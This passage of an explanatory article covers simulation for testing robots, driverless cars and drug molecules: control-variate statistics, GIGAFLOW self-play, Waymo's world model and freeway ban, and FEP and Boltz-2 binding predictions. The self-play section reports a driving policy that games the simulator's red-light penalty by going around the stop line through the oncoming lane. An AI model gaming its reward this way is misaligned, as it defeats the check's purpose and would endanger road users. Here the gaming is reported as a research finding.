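A generated video can also look realistic even if a robot couldn't carry out the movements in it. *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (2026) tested this by inferring robot actions from generated videos and running them on real hardware. For most models, the actions almost never worked, and for the best model they succeeded about 41% of the time. These models generated the movement from a starting image, whereas WorldOracle supplied it.

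### Removing the bias with paired trials

Running some of the same trials on the real robot and in the world model, as Badithela and colleagues did, can also correct for bias in the model. Suppose a policy succeeds in 54% of trials from 50 starting positions on the real robot. The world model predicts 78% from the same positions and 80% from 10,000 others.

The model's estimates are clearly too high, but the difference between 78% and 80% indicates that the 50 positions were slightly harder than average. The model's error affects both figures equally, so it cancels out when they are compared. The researchers can therefore raise the real-world estimate a little, to between 54% and 56%. Simulation only corrects for luck in the choice of starting positions.

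Statisticians call this method control variates. Write R for the average real score in the paired trials, S for the average simulated score in those trials, and M for the average over a very large number of simulated trials. The corrected estimate is

R − b(S − M)

where b determines how large the correction is. S − M is zero on average, so the estimate has no bias for any b chosen in advance. If σ_R and σ_S are the standard deviations of single real and simulated scores, and ρ is the correlation between the paired scores, then the variance for each pair is

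σ_R² − 2bρσ_Rσ_S + b²σ_S²

This is smallest when b = ρσ_R/σ_S, where it equals σ_R²(1 − ρ²). With unlimited simulated trials, researchers therefore need only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original number of real trials for the same precision:

| Correlation between paired trials | Real trials needed, if the original number was 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 19 |

With the best b, any correlation helps at least slightly, but when both scores have the same spread, the full correction (b = 1) helps only if the correlation is above one half.

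ρ is measured for a single policy, and depends on whether the model succeeds and fails from the same starting positions as the real robot. Wang and colleagues and the Veo study instead measured correlation across policies. A model could give every policy exactly the right success rate but do no better than chance at predicting which trials fail. Its correlation across policies would be 1, but its correlation between paired trials would be 0, so this correction would save nothing.

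A paired correlation of 0.9 is hard to reach. For a policy that succeeds half the time in both settings, the real and simulated outcomes would have to agree in 95% of trials. GE-Sim 2.0 scored 72.5 for physical outcomes in the first 30 seconds. If it got 72.5% of such a policy's results right, the correlation would be 0.45 and the correction would save about 20% of the real trials. At 60.3%, its score for whole episodes, the saving would be about 4%. Even a perfect simulator can't predict every result if the real robot sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails from the same starting position.

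*Sim2Val* (2025) tested how closely a walking robot followed the commanded speed, using 200 paired trials and 400 additional simulated ones. The correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, so the correction reduced the variance by only about 0.3%. The paper then used some of the paired trials to learn to predict the real result from the simulated one more accurately, which is a kind of residual model for test scores.

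Practical savings also fall short of the formula because simulated trials are limited. With n paired trials and k additional simulated ones, the fraction of the variance that remains is

1 − ρ² · k/(n + k)

With twice as many additional simulated trials as pairs, researchers get only two thirds of the possible reduction in variance. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance would fall to 46% of its original value instead of 19%. Getting close to 19% takes many more simulated trials, which are slow to run on video models that operate at about real-time speed.

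Researchers also have to estimate the best value of b from the data. Badithela and colleagues warn that an optimistic choice can produce confidence intervals that miss the true success rate more often than they should, especially when real trials are scarce. That is also when researchers most want to save them.

The correction can also be part of training. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) applies it to the error in a network's prediction of future reward. For each recorded real step, the method resets the simulator to the same state, repeats the action and compares the simulated next state with the real one. These paired steps correct the bias, and the many other simulated steps reduce the noise. The simulator must be able to start from any recorded state, which is easy when the state consists of joint positions and speeds. A video model can start from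 recorded images, but images don't always determine the physical state, since two jars that look the same may have different weights.

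## Driverless cars and simulated traffic

Engineers know a car's weight, tyres and brakes well, and can simulate them about as easily as the body of a walking robot. The people around the car are much harder to simulate, but a driverless car most needs practice dealing with them, because real driving gives feedback on serious mistakes very slowly.

### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, calculated how far a driverless car would have to drive to show that it is no more deadly than human drivers. US roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance of a death in any one mile, p, is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A car with exactly this death rate has a chance of about e^(−pn) of driving n miles without a death. For 95% confidence that the car's rate is no higher, this chance has to fall to 5%:

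e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/p = 3.00/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance. A single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would fail the test 95% of the time, and even a car with a tenth of their death rate would fail about one time in four.

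Injuries provide faster feedback than deaths. At the RAND report's rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same calculation requires about 3.9 million miles without an injury. But a low injury rate doesn't prove a low death rate, and every software update changes how the car drives, which makes the earlier miles less relevant. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other ways to test safety.

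### Replayed, simulated and generated traffic

The simplest kind of driving simulation replays a recorded drive with new software in control of the car. It can test whether the software notices a cyclist that the old version missed, or whether its choices match what people did. But the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. If the new software brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the vehicle behind can drive into it. Other drivers also won't respond by slowing down to let the car merge, so replay can't test how the software negotiates with them.

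Simulated drivers can react. Many simulators use the Intelligent Driver Model, which Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. It calculates a car's acceleration from its speed v and the gap s to the vehicle ahead:

acceleration = a·[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v₀ the speed the driver wants, s* the gap the driver wants, and δ, often 4, controls how acceleration tapers off near v₀. Suppose a driver is going 20 metres per second but wants to go 30, with a 30-metre gap. The car accelerates at 24% of its maximum if the actual gap is 40 metres, and brakes gently if it is 30 metres.

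These drivers stay in their lanes and are predictable and cooperative, which makes the test too easy. Distelzweig and colleagues found that a planner that just follows its lane and checks for collisions gets competitive scores on a widely used benchmark. Other simulated drivers learn from recordings. One, called SMART, predicts each road user's next half-second of movement, much as a language model predicts the next word.

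Both replay and simulated drivers usually depend on roads and events that someone has recorded or set up. In February 2026, Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, introduced a world model that can generate new scenes (Waymo, 2026). It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos, and produces both camera images and lidar, the laser measurements of distance that Waymo's cars use. Engineers can request snow or a tornado in words, move other road users, or put an elephant in the road. They can also send the car down a different route from the one it took in a recording, to check whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. Reconstructions made only from the recording break down when the new route is too different, because the cameras did not record the scene from those positions.

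Generated scenes are useful for testing whether the car recognises something strange and responds sensibly, but they can't establish that a real elephant, or a real driver, would move as the model predicts. A sceptic quoted in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) asked, "Where's the ground truth?" Waabi, a rival company, reports a realism score of 99.7% from tests that compare how its software drives in simulation and on the road. Waymo says its own model is the most realistic so far by internal benchmarks, but Axios found that other companies don't share measurements like Waabi's. Even a score of 99.7% could be misleading if the tests consist mostly of ordinary driving, because the remaining 0.3% might include the dangerous moments.

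### GIGAFLOW's 9,500 years of driving

The strongest training result came from self-play, in which a policy practises with copies of itself, so the other drivers improve as it does. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a policy this way in a simulator called GIGAFLOW, where the same neural network controlled every moving car, cyclist and pedestrian. They used no recordings of human driving and none of Waymo's realistic images.

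Each road user had its own destination and its own version of the reward, which put different weights on reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, staying in lane and obeying red lights. Some therefore drove cautiously, many were willing to run a red light, and a few drove against the traffic. Varying goals and rewards in this way is domain randomization applied to road users' behavior. The policy could observe other road users' positions and speeds but not their goals or rewards, so it had to cope with drivers it couldn't predict.

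GIGAFLOW represents traffic as positions, sizes and speeds, which is much faster than drawing images. On eight graphics processors, it ran 38,400 worlds at once with up to 150 road users in each, producing 42 years of driving per hour, or about 360,000 times real time. The full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. The researchers estimated the cost at less than $5 per million kilometres, which puts the full run at less than $8,000.

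The policy then beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks without further training. On one of them, Waymax, it scored 99.16 out of 100 and had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each collision and judged the policy at fault in only five. In 78 others, the car was already touching something at the start, and in 104 the simulated traffic caused an unavoidable crash, for example by swerving into the car. A benchmark can no longer measure whether a policy is getting safer when nearly all the remaining failures come from the benchmark itself.

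In a longer test, the policy drove an average of 3 million kilometres between incidents, compared with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for US drivers. The comparison is biased in the policy's favour because the researchers had reduced the random errors in the cars' movements, and all the other road users were copies of the policy, set to put safety first.

All of these scores come from simulation. Waymax uses recorded human drives, but in this test only the other cars' paths came from the recordings, and a version of the Intelligent Driver Model controlled their speed. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that a self-play policy must be transferred to a real car before anyone can make claims about self-play on real roads. They also left out most of the perception problem. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has since extended self-play to camera-like images,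 but only in a simulator that gives up some realism for speed.

### Driving habits that people don't share

Self-play can also produce the wrong habits. If everyone in a simulator drives on the left, driving on the left is safe there, and the reward gives a policy no incentive to switch. A policy can learn subtler wrong habits in the same way, for example about who goes first at a junction.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope to use the policy in a real car. In 63 tests at junctions and roundabouts, two simulated cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome of only one test. The policy had learned to avoid crashes without learning who has priority, which works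 only if the other driver is equally flexible. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, the car stopped 39% of the time.

The policy also exploited the simulator's rules. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalized crossing it, so the policy sometimes drove around the line through the oncoming lane. On the CARLA benchmark, Sisask and colleagues' policies scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW. Their networks were a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and had much less training, and GIGAFLOW had trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps. Even moving between simulators required randomization. The team's policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the team varied the strength of the steering and acceleration by up to 10%.

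Distelzweig and colleagues measured how much a self-play policy depends on its training partners. They ran it in 1,000 difficult scenarios with different kinds of traffic, alongside a rule-based planner that hadn't trained with anyone. Scores are out of 100:

| Other traffic | Self-play policy | Rule-based planner |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 59.5 | 29.1 |
| SMART, trained on human driving | 48.5 | 30.4 |
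| Intelligent Driver Model | 46.7 | 24.0 |
| Replayed human drives | 38.8 | 20.6 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the policy overfits to its training partners. The clearest evidence is the test with SMART, where the self-play policy lost 11 points while the planner's score rose slightly. The self-play policy lost more with replayed drives, but the planner also lost nearly 30% of its score there, so much of the difficulty probably comes from traffic that doesn't react. The self-play policy still beat the planner in every row. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) also reports that its gains from self-play persisted with replayed human traffic and with policies from separate training runs.

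A little human data can correct many of these habits. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. They then trained a policy through about 60 years of self-play, with a penalty for actions to which the imitating network assigned low probability. With replayed human traffic, the policy caused a collision in 0.7% of scenarios, compared with 2.1% for self-play alone and 1.6% for a model trained on 52 days of human driving. It also drove less hurriedly, kept longer gaps and gave way more often.

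This greatly reduces the real data needed, but the replayed drivers couldn't respond to the policy, and Cornelisse and colleagues don't settle how well the result would hold on real roads. In the 200 hardest scenarios, policies trained this way still caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time.

### Waymo's reconstructed crashes

Waymo has used simulation to study how its cars would have handled fatal crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, started with every fatal crash in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They excluded crashes in conditions where Waymo's cars didn't operate, which left 72, according to Claims Journal (2021). They reconstructed each crash and put a simulated Waymo car in place of one of the drivers.

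The Waymo car avoided the crash in all 52 simulations in which it replaced the driver who had started it. When it replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake, it avoided 82% of crashes, as 9to5Google reported. It avoided or reduced the severity of every crash except those in which another vehicle hit it from behind.

The 52 avoided crashes are weaker evidence than they seem. A car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights will avoid a crash caused by speeding or running a red light. Most human drivers would have avoided these crashes too, since the sample includes only occasions when a particular person failed. The responding role is a better test of skill. But neither role tests for new kinds of crashes that a driverless car might cause, because the study includes only crashes that people had.

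### The safety record and the freeway ban

By October 2018, Waymo had driven 10 million miles on public roads and 7 billion in simulation, as Billington (2018) reported in *Waymo completes 10 million miles of public road testing*. In February 2026, the company reported nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles and "billions" of virtual ones, which is too vague to tell whether the ratio has changed. Simulated distance is a poor measure of progress because it can accumulate quickly, as when GIGAFLOW simulated about a billion miles of driving in ten days.

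In September 2026, Waymo announced that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 271 million driverless miles on real roads through June. It estimates that this amounts to 841 fewer crashes, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

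These are Waymo's own figures, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar conclusion. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Austin seems to have been an exception, judging by Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026).

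It is unclear how much of this safety comes from simulation. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) calls simulation essential for training and testing, and describes large, detailed simulators along with faster versions that run tests at scale. But the cars also benefit from lidar and many millions of miles of real driving, and there is no public comparison with a version of the software trained or tested without simulation.

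The record also has little evidence about freeways, because Waymo compares its cars with human crash rates on surface streets. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars "entered an active construction closure" on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into work zones, and that one had tried to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, its second freeway halt of the year. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of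 its self-driving cars* (2026).

A crash record can be good despite such incidents, because it doesn't include cars that enter a closure and hit nobody. But a car driving through a work zone could easily kill a worker.

Roadworks are common, unlike elephants, and engineers can change the road layout in Waymo's world model. It is not clear from public reports whether Waymo had simulated closures like this one. If not, it could add them. But if the software had already passed tests on simulated closures, those closures probably differed from real ones in some way that mattered, and adding more like them wouldn't help.

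### Events nobody simulated

Simulation can make rare events common, so a car can practise avoiding a wrong-way driver thousands of times. To turn the results into a crash rate, engineers have to add up all the kinds of events:

crashes per mile = f₁·p₁ + f₂·p₂ + …

where f is how often an event occurs per mile of real driving and p is the chance that the car crashes when it does. Simulation can estimate p, if the simulated event is realistic, but f has to come from real roads. If wrong-way drivers are ten times as common as engineers assume, their part of the estimate is ten times too low. An event that nobody has thought of is missing from the sum altogether.

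Such events turn up slowly in real driving. By the same calculation as for deaths, an event that hasn't occurred in 200 million miles could still happen about once every 67 million. Waymo's fleet drove roughly that far between February and June 2026, so it could meet something new every few months. Some of these events will resemble ones the car has practised, and it may cope with them as a walking robot trained on rigid ground coped with mud. A police traffic break is less likely to resemble anything the car has practised, because the right response depends on what the officers want.

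Even familiar situations vary too much for engineers to list every version. In January 2026, US investigators began looking into Waymo cars that had driven improperly near stopped school buses in Austin. Waymo had already changed its software. But its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the change wasn't a total fix because every situation with a bus is different, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026).

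People also respond to how the car drives. A pedestrian who has learned that driverless cars always stop may step out sooner, and a driver may be quicker to cut in front of one. Waymo can record such reactions and train simulated road users on them, but the recordings show only reactions to the software that was driving at the time. If the next version is more assertive, people may react differently, and the company will have to find out how on real roads.

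## Computing how strongly a drug molecule binds

A simulator of molecules can start from equations because atoms follow known physical laws, unlike the drivers and pedestrians around a robotaxi. Most drugs are small molecules that bind to a protein in the body and change what it does. Drug designers want to know how strongly a molecule will bind before anyone makes it.

### What a laboratory measurement costs

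Chemists express binding affinity as the dissociation constant, K_d, which is the concentration of drug at which half of the protein molecules have a drug molecule attached. A smaller K_d means stronger binding. At a drug concentration C, the share of protein with drug attached is

C/(C + K_d)

A drug with a K_d of 10 nanomolar (billionths of a mole per litre) occupies half of the protein molecules at a concentration of 10 nanomolar and 90% of them at 90 nanomolar.

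To measure how strongly a drug binds to a protein, a laboratory mixes the protein with different amounts of the drug and records how much binds or, if the protein is an enzyme, how much it slows down. The test can be quick, but a chemist first has to make the molecule, which typically takes weeks and can cost thousands of dollars. Schrödinger, a company that sells drug-design software, estimates that a traditional project makes and tests about 5,000 molecules over four to six years, or roughly 20 a week. Simulation saves time mainly by showing which molecules aren't worth making.

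### Turning one molecule into another

Free energy perturbation, or FEP, compares two similar molecules. Someone has often already tested molecule A, while molecule B may exist only as a drawing. Free energy takes account of both a system's energy and the number of ways its atoms can arrange themselves, and a drug binds strongly if binding lowers it a lot. The calculation works as follows:

1. Engineers start with a three-dimensional structure of the protein, usually from an X-ray experiment, with molecule A in its binding site and water around it.
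2. The program simulates the atoms' motion. A force field, which is a set of fairly simple formulas, gives the force on every atom. The program moves the atoms a tiny distance and calculates the forces again.
3. It gradually changes A into B through a series of artificial mixtures. In the simplest version, the energy of a mixture is (1 − λ)·U_A + λ·U_B, where U_A and U_B are the energies with each molecule and λ goes from 0 to 1.
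4. It calculates the free energy difference between each mixture and the next, and adds these up.
5. It repeats the whole change with the molecule in water and no protein present.

In *The maximal and current accuracy of rigorous protein-ligand binding free energy calculations*, Ross, Lu and colleagues (2023) used time steps of 4 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). They simulated each mixture for 20 nanoseconds, or 5 million steps. Most changes needed 12 mixtures, but those that altered the molecule's electric charge needed 24.

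For step 4, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives the basic formula:

ΔG = −kT·ln⟨e^(−ΔU/kT)⟩

ΔG is the free energy difference between two neighbouring mixtures, and ΔU is how much the energy would change if the program switched from one to the other with every atom held in place. The angle brackets mean an average over the simulated motion, and kT is the thermal energy, about 0.6 kcal/mol (kilocalories per mole) at room temperature. If the switch would leave the energy unchanged in half of the simulated moments and raise it by 2 kcal/mol in the other half, the plain average would be 1 kcal/mol. The formula gives about 0.4, because moments in which the switch adds less energy count for more. If A and B were very different, such moments would be so rare that the simulation might never reach one. The intermediate mixtures reduce this problem by keeping each switch small.

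The last step gives the difference in binding. Imagine starting with A in water and ending with B in the protein. One route lets A bind and then changes it into B inside the protein, while the other changes A into B in water and then lets B bind. Free energy depends only on the start and the end, so both routes must give the same total:

bind(A) + change in protein = change in water + bind(B)

and therefore

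bind(B) − bind(A) = change in protein − change in water

If changing A into B takes 3 kcal/mol in the protein and 5 in water, B binds more strongly than A by 2 kcal/mol. The program never has to simulate a molecule entering the protein, which could take far longer than 20 nanoseconds. The mixtures are chemically impossible, but that doesn't affect the result.

Forty molecules form 780 pairs, so engineers simulate only some of the changes and infer the rest. They can check the results using closed loops, since the values for changing A into B, B into C and C back into A should add up to zero. Ross and colleagues' software adjusts its results until every loop does. But this check can't detect an error that affects every molecule in the same way, such as a wrong protein structure.

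### What an error of 1 kcal/mol means

A difference in binding free energy translates into a ratio of dissociation constants:

K_d(B)/K_d(A) = e^(difference/kT)

At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol changes K_d by a factor of about 5.4, and an error of 2 kcal/mol by a factor of about 29. If a simulation predicts a K_d of 10 nanomolar but overestimates the binding strength by 1 kcal/mol, the real K_d is about 54 nanomolar. At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, the drug then occupies 16% of the protein instead of half.

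Ross and colleagues compared FEP+, Schrödinger's FEP program, with measurements of over 1,200 molecules. They also collected cases in which two different laboratory tests had measured the same molecules, to find out how well experiments agree with each other. In both comparisons, they looked at differences in binding between pairs of molecules:

| | FEP+ and experiment | Two experiments |
|---|---|---|
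| Typical (root-mean-square) difference | 1.25 kcal/mol | 0.91 kcal/mol |
| Pairs that agree within 1 kcal/mol | 57.5% | 83.0% |
| Pairs that differ by more than 2 kcal/mol | 12.9% | 2.1% |

Some of the 1.25 is the experiments' fault. If two tests with independent errors of equal size typically differ by 0.91, each contributes an error of about 0.64. Removing that from 1.25 leaves about 1.1 kcal/mol for FEP+ itself. (Squared errors add up, so the calculation is √(1.25² − 0.64²).)

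Errors in a real project are likely to be larger, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that this is typical when nobody has yet measured the binding strength. They work for Schrödinger, and they already knew the measured values when they prepared the simulations. They also took most of their test cases from earlier FEP publications, which are more likely to include proteins on which the method works.

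### How much of a predicted advantage is real

Designers make the molecules with the best predictions, and as with robot policies chosen for their simulated scores, the simulator tends to overrate these.

Suppose that the true binding strengths of the candidates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ_t, and the prediction errors are independent of them with a standard deviation of σ_e. If a molecule's prediction is better than the average candidate's by some amount, the share of that advantage that is real, on average, is

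σ_t²/(σ_t² + σ_e²)

If the prediction errors vary as much as the true values, on average half of a candidate's predicted advantage is real. For example, with 1,000 candidates and both standard deviations equal to 1 kcal/mol, the top candidate's prediction will be about 4.6 kcal/mol better than average, which would mean binding over 2,000 times as strongly. Its real advantage will be about 2.3 kcal/mol, or a factor of nearly 50.

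That is still a very useful molecule, and a random choice would on average have had no advantage. The simulator is much less helpful late in a project, when the remaining candidates are similar. If their true values vary by only 0.5 kcal/mol while the errors stay at 1 kcal/mol, only a fifth of the predicted advantage is real.

Chemists can reduce the damage by making and measuring several of the top candidates. The measurements also show whether the predictions work for this protein.

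### Moving proteins, missing water and unfamiliar chemistry

Longer simulations reduce random error, but they don't fix a wrong starting structure or force field. Some proteins change shape over microseconds or longer, so a 20-nanosecond simulation is likely to miss the change. X-ray structures may also lack flexible loops, which engineers have to fill in.

Another problem is that X-ray structures often don't show where the hydrogen atoms are, and these affect a molecule's charge. For TNKS2, a cancer-related protein, some molecules could exist in two charge states. When Ross and colleagues included both, the typical error fell from 2.10 to 1.60 kcal/mol. In another case, a chemical bond that couldn't rotate freely during the simulation caused an error of 3.4 kcal/mol until they changed the set-up by hand.

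Water can also get trapped between the drug and the protein. If B pushes out a water molecule that A left in place, the simulation has to let that molecule escape, even though it may have no open path out. Ross and colleagues' software handles this by inserting and deleting water molecules as it runs.

Force fields are least reliable for chemistry unlike the examples they were fitted to. The benchmark left out drugs containing transition metals such as platinum, for which researchers were still developing methods. Machine-learned potentials, which are neural networks that approximate slow quantum calculations, may eventually replace force fields.

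Because so much can go wrong, engineers usually test the simulation on molecules already measured in a laboratory before trusting it with new ones. FEP therefore requires real data on each new protein, including a structure and, preferably, some measured molecules.

### Boltz-2 and the value of speed

A neural network can predict binding directly, without a simulation. The best-known example is *Boltz-2* (Passaro, Corso and colleagues, 2025), which takes the protein's sequence and the drug's chemical formula, predicts how the two fit together, and then estimates both the chance that they bind and how strongly. Its training data included about 1.2 million binding measurements on some 2,000 groups of similar proteins. Measurements from different laboratories don't match well, so the training gave more weight to differences between molecules in the same test.

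Passaro and colleagues report that Boltz-2 is more than 1,000 times faster than FEP. In a later independent test, Boltz-2 took about 75 seconds per molecule on one graphics processor, so a method 1,000 times slower would take about 21 hours. With 300 such processors, 10,000 molecules would take about 40 minutes with Boltz-2 and about a month with the slower method.

On four proteins from a standard FEP benchmark, Boltz-2's predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with experiment. Ross and colleagues' results for FEP+ on their larger benchmark correspond to a correlation of about 0.75.

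A faster method can find a better molecule despite being less accurate, because it can screen more candidates. If a method's predictions have a correlation of ρ with the true values, and both follow bell curves, a molecule predicted to be z standard deviations above average will truly be about ρ·z above average. In about the same computing time, FEP can score 1,000 molecules and Boltz-2 can score a million. The best of 1,000 predictions is typically 3.2 standard deviations above average, so the molecule chosen with FEP should be about 0.75 × 3.2 = 2.4 above average. The best of a million is typically 4.9 above average, so the molecule chosen with Boltz-2 should be about 0.66 × 4.9 = 3.2 above average.

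But this works only if the correlation is as high across a million varied molecules as it was across short lists of related ones. Boltz-2's correlation exceeded 0.55 on three of eight confidential projects at the drug company Recursion, and its performance on the other five was limited. It also doesn't explicitly account for water, ions or helper molecules when it predicts binding, and it often misses large changes in the protein's shape.

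Passaro and colleagues tried it as a first filter on two catalogues of purchasable molecules, more than 500,000 in total, to find ones that bind the enzyme TYK2. They then ran an FEP method on the top ten from each catalogue. The FEP method predicted that 18 of these 20 would bind, and that none of ten randomly chosen molecules would. Nobody measured the molecules in a laboratory, so the result shows only that the two simulators' predictions agree for a protein on which both were already known to work well.

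### Independent tests of Boltz-2

Outside tests suggest that Boltz-2 is better at separating binders from non-binders than at ranking the binders. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reviews several of these tests. In one large test, Boltz-2 ranked a random binder above a random non-binder about 75% of the time, compared with 58% to 65% for docking, an older method that fits a molecule into the protein and scores the fit with a rough formula. On ten varied proteins, however, Boltz-2 was barely better than docking at predicting binding strength. For molecular glues, which hold two proteins together, its predictions had zero or negative correlation with experiment on four of six targets.

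The review also describes tests in which Boltz-2's estimates hardly changed when researchers moved the molecule or altered the part of the protein that it binds to. In a simulation of the forces between atoms, both changes would have affected the result. Boltz-2's estimates seem to depend heavily on how closely a molecule resembles those in its training data. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) reports a result consistent with this explanation. Boltz-2 and a model based on known drug molecules agreed on only one of four proteins, the one for which public databases contained similar compounds.

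The largest test gave a more confusing result. In *Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Boltz-2 on over 38,000 molecules designed for two proteins, TNKS2 and an enzyme from the COVID-19 virus. They compared its predictions with those of ESMACS, their own physics-based method, which is less rigorous than FEP. The two methods' predictions had a correlation of 0.45 for TNKS2 and 0.24 for the viral enzyme. Among the 100 molecules that Boltz-2 ranked highest for each protein, the correlation was close to zero.

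Selecting only the top-scoring molecules could explain most of that last result. The predictions within each top 100 were within 1 kcal/mol of one another, while running Boltz-2 twice on the same molecule could change its prediction by up to about 1.5 kcal/mol. The order within each top 100 was therefore mostly noise, even if the molecules were better than average as a group.

Wan and colleagues then compared both methods with published laboratory measurements of 1,137 molecules for TNKS2. Boltz-2 had a correlation of 0.77 and ESMACS only 0.23. They blame the measurements, since different laboratories' values for the same molecule had an average correlation of just 0.56. They also point out that even the molecules published after Boltz-2's training closely resemble older ones, so memorization may have raised its score. That is a good reason to doubt that it would do as well on new chemistry.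 But ESMACS's low score makes it a poor standard for judging Boltz-2.

Newer models use less structural detail. *TerraBind* (2026) uses simplified structures, which makes it fast enough to screen millions of molecules. *STORM* (2026) doesn't use a three-dimensional structure. In one of its comparisons, a combination of models reached a correlation of 0.58 on a standard benchmark, while a model given no information about the protein reached 0.51. On a broader test with 278 proteins, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.26. Much of the score on such benchmarks can therefore come from general patterns, such as larger molecules tending to bind more strongly, which reveal little about how a molecule fits a particular protein.

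### Zasocitinib

The development of zasocitinib shows what physics-based simulation can save in a drug project. The drug blocks TYK2, an enzyme involved in psoriasis and other immune diseases. Nimbus Therapeutics, a company co-founded by Schrödinger's chief executive, wanted a molecule that would bind TYK2 but not three closely related enzymes, because blocking those can cause heart problems and blood clots.

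Its first attempt targeted the part of TYK2 that carries out its reaction, a part that is almost identical in all four enzymes. According to Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* (2024), the team came up with 4,000 promising molecules and used FEP+ to predict how strongly they would bind, how selective they would be and how well they would dissolve. Chemists made 46 of them, and nine met all the project's requirements in laboratory tests. One in five is a good success rate for three demanding requirements, although the team didn't make a random sample for comparison.

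Then researchers at Bristol Myers Squibb showed that a different part of TYK2 was a better target, and Nimbus started again. Within three months the team found several molecular cores that bound very strongly, and in less than two years it had a candidate, zasocitinib. *Selective TYK2 Inhibition*, an account by Schrödinger's own staff in Extrapolations, reports that more than 13,000 molecules were scored with FEP+ and estimates that testing them in a laboratory would have taken over five years. But a traditional project wouldn't have made all 13,000, so the estimate doesn't show that simulation saved five years.

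Nimbus's founders had hoped to get five candidates in two years for $10 million. Instead, the company's chief executive, Keiper (2023), recalls that they got one in five years for $50 million, though that sum also paid for other projects and for developing the technology.

Simulation helps much less once a candidate is ready. Zasocitinib went through several rounds of human trials, the last involving nearly 3,000 patients. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that, in a direct comparison, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, against 14% for Bristol Myers Squibb's TYK2 drug. The US regulator is due to decide on approval in mid-March 2027, more than four years after Nimbus reported the mid-stage results and about 16 years after the company chose TYK2 as a target.

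### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target and to design a molecule for it. The target is TNIK, a protein involved in scarring, and the drug, rentosertib, is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from discovering the target to choosing a candidate for preclinical testing took 18 months. This time saving includes finding the target, which is usually a separate research effort.

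A 12-week trial then tested rentosertib in 71 patients, divided into a placebo group and three groups on different doses. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group that took the highest single daily dose. This result is encouraging, but groups of about 18 patients are too small to estimate the benefit reliably. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports side effects including rare cases of liver toxicity.

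The Phase 3 trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks. The first patient received a dose on 9 September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says in Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) that the company's fastest projects have reached a candidate in 9 to 18 months, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

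### Why people still have to take the drug

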